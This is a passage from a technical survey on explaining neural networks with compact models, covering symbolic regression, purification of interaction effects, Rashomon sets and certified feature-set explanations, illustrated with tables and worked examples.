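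Belrose and Rigg altered the test images by removing the ten input directions that the linear fit uses. Removing four of them cut the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to about chance, although people could still read the digits. This is good evidence that the network relies on these directions. It doesn't show that the polynomial's outputs are accurate on unusual images, because a polynomial can use the right directions and still give the wrong values along them. For data that are far from normal, the researchers recommend using their solution as a starting point and fitting it further on real samples.

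### Splitting a function before searching for a formula

Polynomials are a poor way to write functions such as $\sqrt{x}$ or $\cos x$. Symbolic regression searches a wider range of expressions, built from operations such as addition, division, logarithms and cosines. The number of expressions grows exponentially with their length, so a direct search soon becomes impractical.

Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, use a network to break the problem into smaller ones.

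1. Train a network with smooth activation functions on the data.
2. Test whether the function is a sum or a product of separate parts. The method takes a rectangle of inputs and predicts the output at the fourth corner from the other three. For a sum, the error is the four-corner difference.
3. Use the network's gradients to test whether some inputs matter only through a single combined quantity.
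4. Replace those inputs with the combined quantity, and repeat the tests on what remains.
5. Search for a formula for each part, by fitting polynomials and by trying expressions in order of complexity.

To illustrate the gradient test, take $f = x_1^2x_2^2x_3$. Its slope in $x_1$ divided by its slope in $x_2$ is $x_2/x_1$, whatever the value of $x_3$, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be combined into one quantity, their product. For $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3$, the ratio is $(x_2+x_3)/x_1$, which changes with $x_3$, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ cannot be combined. The first function has an interaction of order 3 that an additive model could not divide into smaller terms, but the method can still split it into two simple steps.

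The method can repeat this many times. Given data on how four velocities combine in special relativity, it merged the first two into one variable, merged that with the third, and found the remaining two-variable formula by brute force.

The table shows the share of problems solved, compared with the first version of AI Feynman and a 2009 method by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson. A solution had to match the true formula exactly, apart from tiny errors in irrational constants.

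| Problems | Schmidt and Lipson | First AI Feynman | AI Feynman 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 basic physics formulas | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 harder formulas | 15% | 85% | 90% |
| 12 formulas with separable parts | 42% | 42% | 100% |
| 10 probability distributions | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The largest gain is on formulas chosen for the structure that the new tests detect. The method can still fail on a complicated function of one variable, which the tests can't split, or on a formula that needs an operation missing from the allowed list.

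These results show that the method recovers the formula behind the data, but not how closely that formula matches the network. Udrescu and colleagues use the network only to find the structure, and they treat the network's inaccuracies as errors the search should tolerate.

### Formulas for parts of a network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, fit formulas to the internal parts of a network instead. They trained graph networks to predict how simulated particles accelerate. One part of the network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second part turns the total into an acceleration.

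Physical forces also add up in this way. The researchers argue that if a message has only as many components as the force, and the network predicts perfectly, the messages must be a linear transformation of the true forces. They therefore either limited messages to two or three components, or allowed 100 components and penalised large values, which pushed most of them to zero. After training, they recorded the component that varied most and used symbolic regression to express it in terms of the particles' masses, charges and positions.

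Dividing the network also shrinks the search. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching them separately means considering two billion formulas instead of $10^{18}$ combinations. The researchers found nothing meaningful when they ran symbolic regression directly on data from six particles.

The table shows results for two kinds of three-dimensional simulation. "Match with force" is the $R^2$ between the strongest message components and the true force.

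| Simulation | Message | Prediction error | Match with force | Force law found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 100 components | 0.11 | 0.04 | no |
| Springs | 100 with penalty | 0.09 | 1.00 | yes |
| Springs | 3 components | 0.11 | 1.00 | yes |
| Charges | 100 components | 1.2 | 0.01 | no |
| Charges | 100 with penalty | 0.94 | 0.00 | no |
| Charges | 3 components | 0.99 | 0.98 | yes |

In eight simulations, symbolic regression found the correct law every time from the networks with few components, six times from those with the penalty, and never from the unrestricted ones. For charges, the network with the penalty predicted slightly better than the one with three components, but its messages looked nothing like forces. A network can therefore predict well without containing the physical law in a form that symbolic regression can find.

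*SymTorch* (2026) turns this approach into a general software tool. It records the inputs and outputs of a chosen block of a network, fits a separate formula to each output, and can then replace the block with those formulas while the rest of the network keeps running.

### Length against accuracy

Symbolic regression usually returns a list of formulas, each the most accurate of its length. Cranmer and colleagues give such a list for particles in two dimensions whose attraction is inversely proportional to the distance between them. In these formulas, $m_2$ is the other particle's mass, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances along each axis, and $r$ is the total distance. Length is the number of symbols in a formula, and error is measured against the network's message.

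| Length | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $-34.8\Delta x/r^2$ | 31.2 |
| 10 | $-15.6m_2\Delta x/r^2$ | 7.93 |
| 14 | $(10.7\Delta y - 15.5m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 2.48 |
| 16 | $(4.59m_2\Delta y - 15.5m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 0.47 |
| 18 | $(4.55m_2\Delta y - 15.5m_2\Delta x)/r^2 - 0.238$ | 0.42 |
| 22 | $(4.53m_2\Delta y - 15.0m_2\Delta x - 1.53\Delta x)/r^2 - 0.209$ | 0.38 |

The researchers choose the formula with the largest proportional drop in error for each added symbol. This gives the formula of length 16, which has the form of the true law. The longest formula includes a term, $-1.53\Delta x/r^2$, that doesn't depend on mass and isn't part of the law, but brings the formula closer to what the network computes. Someone studying gravity should leave this term out, but it might be worth keeping to check the network.

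### Formulas that agree only on the data

Several formulas can fit the same data about equally well. Udrescu and colleagues obtained three formulas from data on kinetic energy: Einstein's, the classical $\tfrac12mv^2$, and an unfamiliar one, $mc^2(1/\cos(v/c) - 1)$. The table gives the energy calculated from each formula, in units of $mc^2$.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Classical | Cosine | Einstein |
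|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00500 | 0.00502 | 0.00504 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.155 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.609 | 1.294 |

Noisy data covering only speeds up to a tenth of the speed of light would hardly distinguish the three formulas. A preference for short formulas would then select the classical one, which is the least accurate at high speeds.

A formula's length also depends on which operations are permitted. For one probability distribution from quantum physics, the method selected $\cos(\cos\theta)$ over the correct $\cos^2\theta$. After rescaling, the two differ by at most about 0.02, and the first takes fewer symbols when only cosine and multiplication are available. The nested cosine is an artifact of the search and has no physical meaning to explain.

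If two formulas for a network disagree at some input, running the network on that input shows which formula is closer to the network's output. That output may still be wrong about the world if the input lies outside the training data.

### A better description of the phenomenon than of the network

Cranmer and colleagues also applied their method to simulated clumps of dark matter to predict the density around each one. They left out the densest 20% of cases, trained a network on the rest and extracted a formula. They then refitted the formula's constants to the same training data.

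| | Error on training data | Error on the densest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula is less accurate than the network on cases like those in the training data but much more accurate on cases left out of training. On the left-out cases, the formula's average error is 0.089 and the network's is 0.142, so their outputs must differ by at least 0.053 on average.

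A short formula can't reproduce most of a network's small errors, and refitting its constants removes more of them. If the phenomenon follows a simple law, both effects bring the formula closer to that law and further from the network. This helps a physicist, but an auditor who relied on the formula would underestimate the network's errors in dense regions.

Recent methods differ in whether they seek a formula for the data or for an existing network. *SMILE* (2026) trains a compact network on data, then prunes it and rounds its constants until an exact expression remains. *Distillation of a Normalising Flow into a Compact Symbolic Expression* (2026) trains a student model to reproduce the scores of an existing network, which rates how unusual particle collisions are at the Large Hadron Collider. The student takes up to 57 inputs, and training removes unneeded inputs, weights and terms.

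SymTorch replaces a block of a network with a formula, which allows a direct check of the formula. If the network's outputs barely change after the swap, the formula is a good substitute for the block on the inputs tested. The formula may still differ from the block in ways that have little effect on the network's outputs, so its error on the block's own outputs matters too.

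## Why the terms of a compact model can mislead

A compact model can reproduce a network perfectly and still mislead readers. People read its terms one at a time, as curves and surfaces, but only the sum of the terms has to match the network, and many different sets of terms have the same sum.

### One function, many sets of terms

Adding any function of $x_1$ to the curve for $x_1$ and subtracting it from the surface for $x_1$ and $x_2$ does not change any prediction. The table shows three ways to write the AND unit for inputs of 0 and 1.

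| Form | Constant | Effect of each input (off, on) | Pair term at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| B | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1, −1, −1 |
| C | 1/4 | −1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, −1/4, −1/4, 1/4 |

A reader of form A would conclude that neither input has any effect without the other. A reader of form B would conclude that each input raises the output by 1 and that their interaction only lowers it. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) use such examples to argue that AND and OR, which look like different kinds of interaction, are both main effects plus the pattern in form C. They call the two interactions identical, although the signs are opposite in their own equations.

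Polynomials have the same problem. For example,

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = (x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1.$$

The same function can be written with different terms, as in $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2=(1+x_1)(1+x_2)-1$, where only the left side has main effects. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the product on the left accounts for a third of the output's variance, while the product on the right accounts for all of it. Requiring the product to average zero doesn't make the terms unique. The product $x_1x_2$ can be replaced by $x_1(x_2-\beta)$, which averages zero for every $\beta$, if the coefficient of $x_1$ is changed to $1+\beta$, which can be any number.

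The four-corner difference of the pair term is the same in every form (1 in all three rows of the table), because any function of a single input cancels out of it. To tell whether two surfaces describe the same interaction, a reader should therefore compare these differences rather than the surfaces' heights.

### Purification

Lengerich and his co-authors choose one form by keeping interactions as small as possible. They define a pure interaction as variance in the outcome that no smaller set of inputs can describe. For a pair, this means that every slice of the surface averages to zero. If $w(a,b)$ is the share of cases with $x_1=a$ and $x_2=b$, then

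$$\sum_a w(a,b)\,f_{12}(a,b) = 0 \ \text{ for every } b, \qquad \sum_b w(a,b)\,f_{12}(a,b) = 0 \ \text{ for every } a.$$

With independent inputs, the result is the functional ANOVA.

Their algorithm works on any model made of tables, such as a set of boosted trees. It calculates the weighted average of a row in a pair's table, subtracts it from each entry in the row and adds it to the main effect for that row's value. It does this for every row, then for every column, and repeats until all the averages are zero. Finally, it moves the averages of the main effects into the constant. If the model has triples, the algorithm first moves their averages into the pairs.

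In form A with equal weights, the row for $x_1=0$ averages 0 and the row for $x_1=1$ averages 1/2. Subtracting these averages leaves 0 and 0 in the first row, and −1/2 and 1/2 in the second. The columns now average −1/4 and 1/4, and subtracting those gives the pair term of form C. The main effect of $x_1$ is now 0 or 1/2, so its average of 1/4 goes into the constant.

With equal weights, one pass is enough. For other weights, Lengerich and colleagues state a theorem under which the amount left to move at least halves at each step. This bound seems too optimistic when inputs are correlated. With two 0/1 inputs that are each on half the time and have a correlation of 0.9, a step can leave 90% of the amount still to be moved. The algorithm still converges, but it takes longer.

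### Plots before and after

The researchers purified additive models trained on three real data sets. The first concerned COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained models to predict reoffending and to copy the score. Before purification, many main effects in the boosted trees had the opposite sign from those in Explainable Boosting Machines, but afterward the two kinds of model largely agreed. An auditor who read the unpurified curves could have reported that a feature lowers the score when it actually raises the score.

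On the California housing data, the unpurified surface for latitude and longitude showed the highest property prices in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this false peak and separated out the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

The third data set covered deaths in intensive care. Explainable Boosting Machines fit main effects before interactions, so purification should have little to move from the interactions into the main effects. Their curve for age barely changed, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appears in many interactions, changed noticeably. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification doesn't change the model's predictions, so the jaggedness must already have been in the interaction surfaces.

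Tests with planted interactions can mislead in the same way. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) tested random forests on data from several formulas for two genetic variants, including one they called "interaction only" and one they called "synergistic", and concluded that random forests are poor at learning interactions. Lengerich and colleagues purified these formulas and showed that the interaction was equally strong in both, while the main effects were three times as strong in the second. This leads to a different conclusion, that the forests found the interaction more easily when the main effects were strong.

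### The same function on different data

Purified terms are unique, but they depend on the data. Let the network compute $x_1x_2$, where each input is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The pure interaction is $(x_1-p)(x_2-p)$, with variance $p^2(1-p)^2$, and the output has variance $p^2(1-p^2)$. The interaction's share is therefore

$$\frac{p^2(1-p)^2}{p^2(1-p^2)} = \frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

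| How often each input is 1 | Share of variance due to the interaction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 5% |

The function and its four-corner difference of 1 are the same in every row. When both inputs are usually 1, changing either one nearly always changes the output, so the main effects explain almost all the variance. The pair term is then 0.01 in the 81% of cases where both inputs are 1, and 0.81 in the 1% where both are 0. Two hospitals using the same network on different patients could correctly report different shares of variance for the same interaction, 82% at the first and 5% at the second. If the second hospital drops small terms to keep its student readable, it may drop the interaction.

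Lengerich and colleagues weighted the cells in three ways: equally, by each cell's share of the training cases, and by a mixture of the two. The purified effects sometimes changed greatly. On COMPAS, the main effects varied in size but kept their signs. They conclude that a plot of the effects means little unless it comes with the distribution used to compute them.

Whether features interact also depends on the scale of the output. The product $x_1x_2$ has an interaction, but its logarithm, $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, does not. The same issue arises with classifiers, which can be explained in terms of log-odds or probabilities. Suppose a classifier starts at log-odds of −4 and each of two features adds 2. The features don't interact in the log-odds, but the probabilities are about 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with either one alone and 0.50 with both, so their four-corner difference is 0.28.

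### Correlated inputs

Correlation between inputs makes it harder to say how much each term contributes. Suppose again that each input to the AND unit is on half the time, but that the inputs now have a correlation of 0.8, so they agree in 90% of cases. The purified interaction accounts for 9% of the variance, down from 33% when the inputs are independent, and each main effect accounts for 25%. The remaining 40% comes from the covariance between the two main effects, and there is no natural way to divide it between them.

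The interaction now has two reasonable definitions. Purification with the real data gives a pair term of 0.05 when the inputs agree and −0.45 when they differ. Purification with independently drawn inputs ignores the correlation and gives 0.25 and −0.25, as before. Masked outputs involve the same choice between being "true to the data" and "true to the model".

Lengerich and colleagues argue that inputs should be weighted by their true distribution, although they concede that it is seldom known. This weighting excludes impossible inputs, such as houses in the ocean. The opposing argument is that a network responds to a given patient in the same way however many similar patients there are, so a description of the network shouldn't change when the population does. Each position seems right for a different question. Someone who wants to know why predictions vary within a population needs that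 population's weights. An auditor who wants to know what a network would do with an unusual applicant is better off with a fixed, stated distribution, or with four-corner differences at realistic inputs, which need no weights.

Independent draws still produce strange combinations of feature values. For this reason, Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025), in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, call the H-statistic unreliable when features are highly correlated. They rank pairs by how much each one improves an additive model of French car insurance claims. In the first round, the best pair was the driver's bonus-malus level (a rating based on past claims) and the make of car, followed by bonus-malus level and region. After they added the first pair, the best remaining pair was the driver's age and bonus-malus level. So the importance of an interaction can also depend on which other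 terms are already in the model.

### Models that are equally accurate

So far the function has stayed fixed, but training could have produced a different one. A Rashomon set contains all models whose error is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of a reference model's. *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how much interactions differ within such a set.

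One interaction score is based on how much the model's error rises when features are shuffled. The score for a pair is the rise from shuffling both features, minus the rises from shuffling each one separately. This measures an interaction in the error, which is not quite the same as an interaction in the output. For example, suppose a model outputs $x_1+x_2$ and makes no mistakes, and its inputs are independent with variance 1. Shuffling either input gives a root mean squared error of 1.41 and shuffling both gives 2, so the pair scores −0.83 even though the model is additive.

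To find other accurate models, they kept one trained network and multiplied its inputs by adjustable numbers. They moved these numbers up or down in small steps until the error had risen by $\epsilon$. They then compared the range of scores with the ranges they got by slightly altering the trained weights and by training again from new random starting weights. The table shows the ranges for a network trained on records of 7,214 defendants, with $\epsilon = 0.05$. The scores are in units of 0.00001.

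| Pair | Rescaled inputs | Altered weights | New random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, race | −89 to 207 | −26 to 11 | −0.8 to 0.6 |
| Age, prior offences | −122 to 198 | −17 to 14 | −1.0 to 1.2 |
| Age, gender | −178 to 134 | −11 to 14 | −2.0 to 1.7 |
| Age, juvenile crimes | −167 to 250 | −19 to 14 | −1.3 to 0.8 |
| Age, current charge | −257 to 268 | −30 to 35 | −1.2 to 1.6 |

Li and colleagues present the wide ranges in the first column as an advantage of their search, and conclude that interactions can vary dramatically between similarly accurate models. This is true of the models they constructed, but most people who worry about stability want to know what would happen if they retrained the network. Across retrained networks, the ranges are 85 to 206 times narrower. The sign of the score still varies for every pair in the table, but the scores are so close to zero that these features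 may hardly interact.

In another experiment, they trained an accurate network on the function from Archipelago's tests on which NID's AUC was only 0.56. They take the low score as a sign that an accurate network can miss the true interactions, although NID itself may be at fault. When they searched for models of similar accuracy, every feature pair's range of interaction strengths crossed the threshold for an interaction. One of the four pairs they plot does not interact in the function, so the search shows which interactions are compatible with good predictions but not which are real.

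When the inputs are independent, accuracy limits how much two models' terms can disagree. If each model has a root mean squared error of 0.1, the root mean squared difference between their outputs is at most 0.2. The difference between their purified terms for a pair of features is one part of that difference, so it can't exceed 0.2 either. A strong interaction must therefore appear in both models, though a weak one may not. The limit is loose when labels are noisy, because even the best model then has a large error. It no longer holds when inputs are correlated, because one model may use a feature where another uses its near-copy.

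Later work has looked for better ways to explore these sets. In *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, Li, Deng and Barnard (2026) want a method that works with any model and measure of error and returns a few accurate models whose explanations differ as much as possible. By design, such a sample shows which explanations are possible but not which are typical. The choice of student model is also open. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) approximate the whole set of nearly optimal additive models so that experts can choose among them.

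None of this affects a claim about one particular network, but a claim about the world needs more evidence. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes the reasoning behind Rashomon sets as a hope that some of the models reflect the process that generated the data and give features similar importance. Finding an interaction in several retrained networks, in a different kind of model, and in new data would be reasonable evidence that it exists outside the network. Agreement among models trained on a single data set is weaker evidence, because they can all learn the same chance pattern or the same proxy for a missing feature.

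### Explaining a single prediction

Even after we choose a student and purify its terms, a loan applicant may still ask which facts about them decided the outcome. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* looks for the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction. If those features keep their values, the predicted class stays the same however the others vary within a permitted range.

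Finding which features guarantee a decision is fairly easy in a purely additive model. Suppose the model approves any score of 0 or more, the current score is 5, and varying each of four features could lower it by at most 1, 1, 2 and 4. The first three can lower the score by 4 in total, so fixing the fourth at its current value guarantees approval. Finding each maximum drop requires a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, and the number of checks grows only linearly with the size of the model.

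Interactions undermine this method because the effect of freeing one feature depends on which others are free. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that for some fixed maximum interaction order, the problem is as hard in the worst case as it is for an unrestricted network. Under standard assumptions, it can require exponentially many queries to a verifier, even if each is answered instantly. The proof turns each clause of a logical formula into one small term of the model. It doesn't establish which order is enough, so whether models with only pairwise interactions are this hard remains open. But even for these models, checking a single set of features means minimising a sum of pairwise terms, which is NP-hard in general.

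The paper gives two ways around the problem. The first uses a stricter test, called strong sufficiency, which evaluates each term at its own worst values for the free features, even if two terms then use different values for the same feature. The paper's example has three binary features and the input $(1,0,1)$, with $x_1$ and $x_3$ fixed and $x_2$ free.

| $x_2$ | Term for $x_1, x_2$ | Term for $x_2, x_3$ | Sum |
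|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is 1 either way, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ guarantee a positive score. The stricter test sets $x_2=0$ in the first term and $x_2=1$ in the second, which gives −4, so the set fails. A set that passes always provides a valid guarantee, but it may be larger than necessary. The stricter test lets the algorithm study each term separately and finish in only a linear number of rounds, although each round still involves hard optimisation problems.

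The result of the stricter test depends on how the model is written. If, when $x_2=1$, we subtract 5 from the first term and add 5 to the second, the terms become −2 and 3 for both values of $x_2$. The model makes the same predictions, but the set now passes the test. Rewriting a model in an equivalent form can therefore change the size of a certified explanation as well as how its plots look.

The second way keeps the ordinary test but restricts the model. The algorithm merges terms that share a feature, and the problem is tractable if every merged group is small. Even a short list of pairs can produce a large group. The pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} stay separate because they share no features, but the pairs {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, ..., {19,20} merge into one group of 20 features.

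The researchers compared both approaches with two greedy searches on nine data sets, using models that each contained curves and pairs. A greedy search starts with all the features and drops one at a time as long as the guarantee holds. The table shows the average share of features in the explanation. For greedy search, it gives the better of the two results in each case.

| Data | All pairs: strict test | All pairs: greedy | Small groups: exact | Small groups: greedy |
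|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 25.7% | 45.2% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| Bike sharing | 33.5% | 36.3% | 23.5% | 29.1% |
| Breast cancer | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| California housing | 19.7% | 16.0% | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| COMPAS | 50.6% | 39.9% | 19.7% | 23.7% |
| Diabetes | 10.2% | 9.8% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| German credit | 64.9% | 73.9% | 31.3% | 54.8% |
| Heart disease | 29.1% | 27.1% | 18.9% | 24.5% |
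| HELOC (home loans) | 38.4% | 72.0% | 21.1% | 55.2% |

The strict test gives the smallest explanations on four of the nine data sets, and the exact method for small groups does so on all nine, as the theory predicts. The strict test is also the fastest on eight data sets, and the exact method is the fastest on seven. On COMPAS with all pairs, the strict test took an average of 26 seconds per case, while the faster of the greedy searches took 30 minutes. Some of the greedy averages are hard to interpret because one greedy search ran out of time on all but 4 of the 200 German credit cases.

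These explanations are short partly because the guarantee covers only changes of at most 0.1 in each free feature, which for a continuous feature is a tenth of a standard deviation. When the researchers let the continuous features in the heart disease data vary over their full range, the average explanation under the strict test grew from 29% of the features to 61%, or about eight out of 13.

Including interactions in a model can shorten its explanations. On COMPAS, explanations averaged 3.7 features for a purely additive model and 2.6 for a slightly more accurate model with small groups of pairs. But larger interactions soon become impractical. On bike sharing, raising the maximum interaction order from 2 to 4 increased accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% and reduced the share of cases the method could solve within an hour from nearly all to 32%.

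For an ordinary network, the paper suggests detecting the network's interactions with Enouen and Liu's method, fitting an additive model with those interactions, and explaining that model instead. The guarantee then applies to the additive model's predictions but not to the network's.
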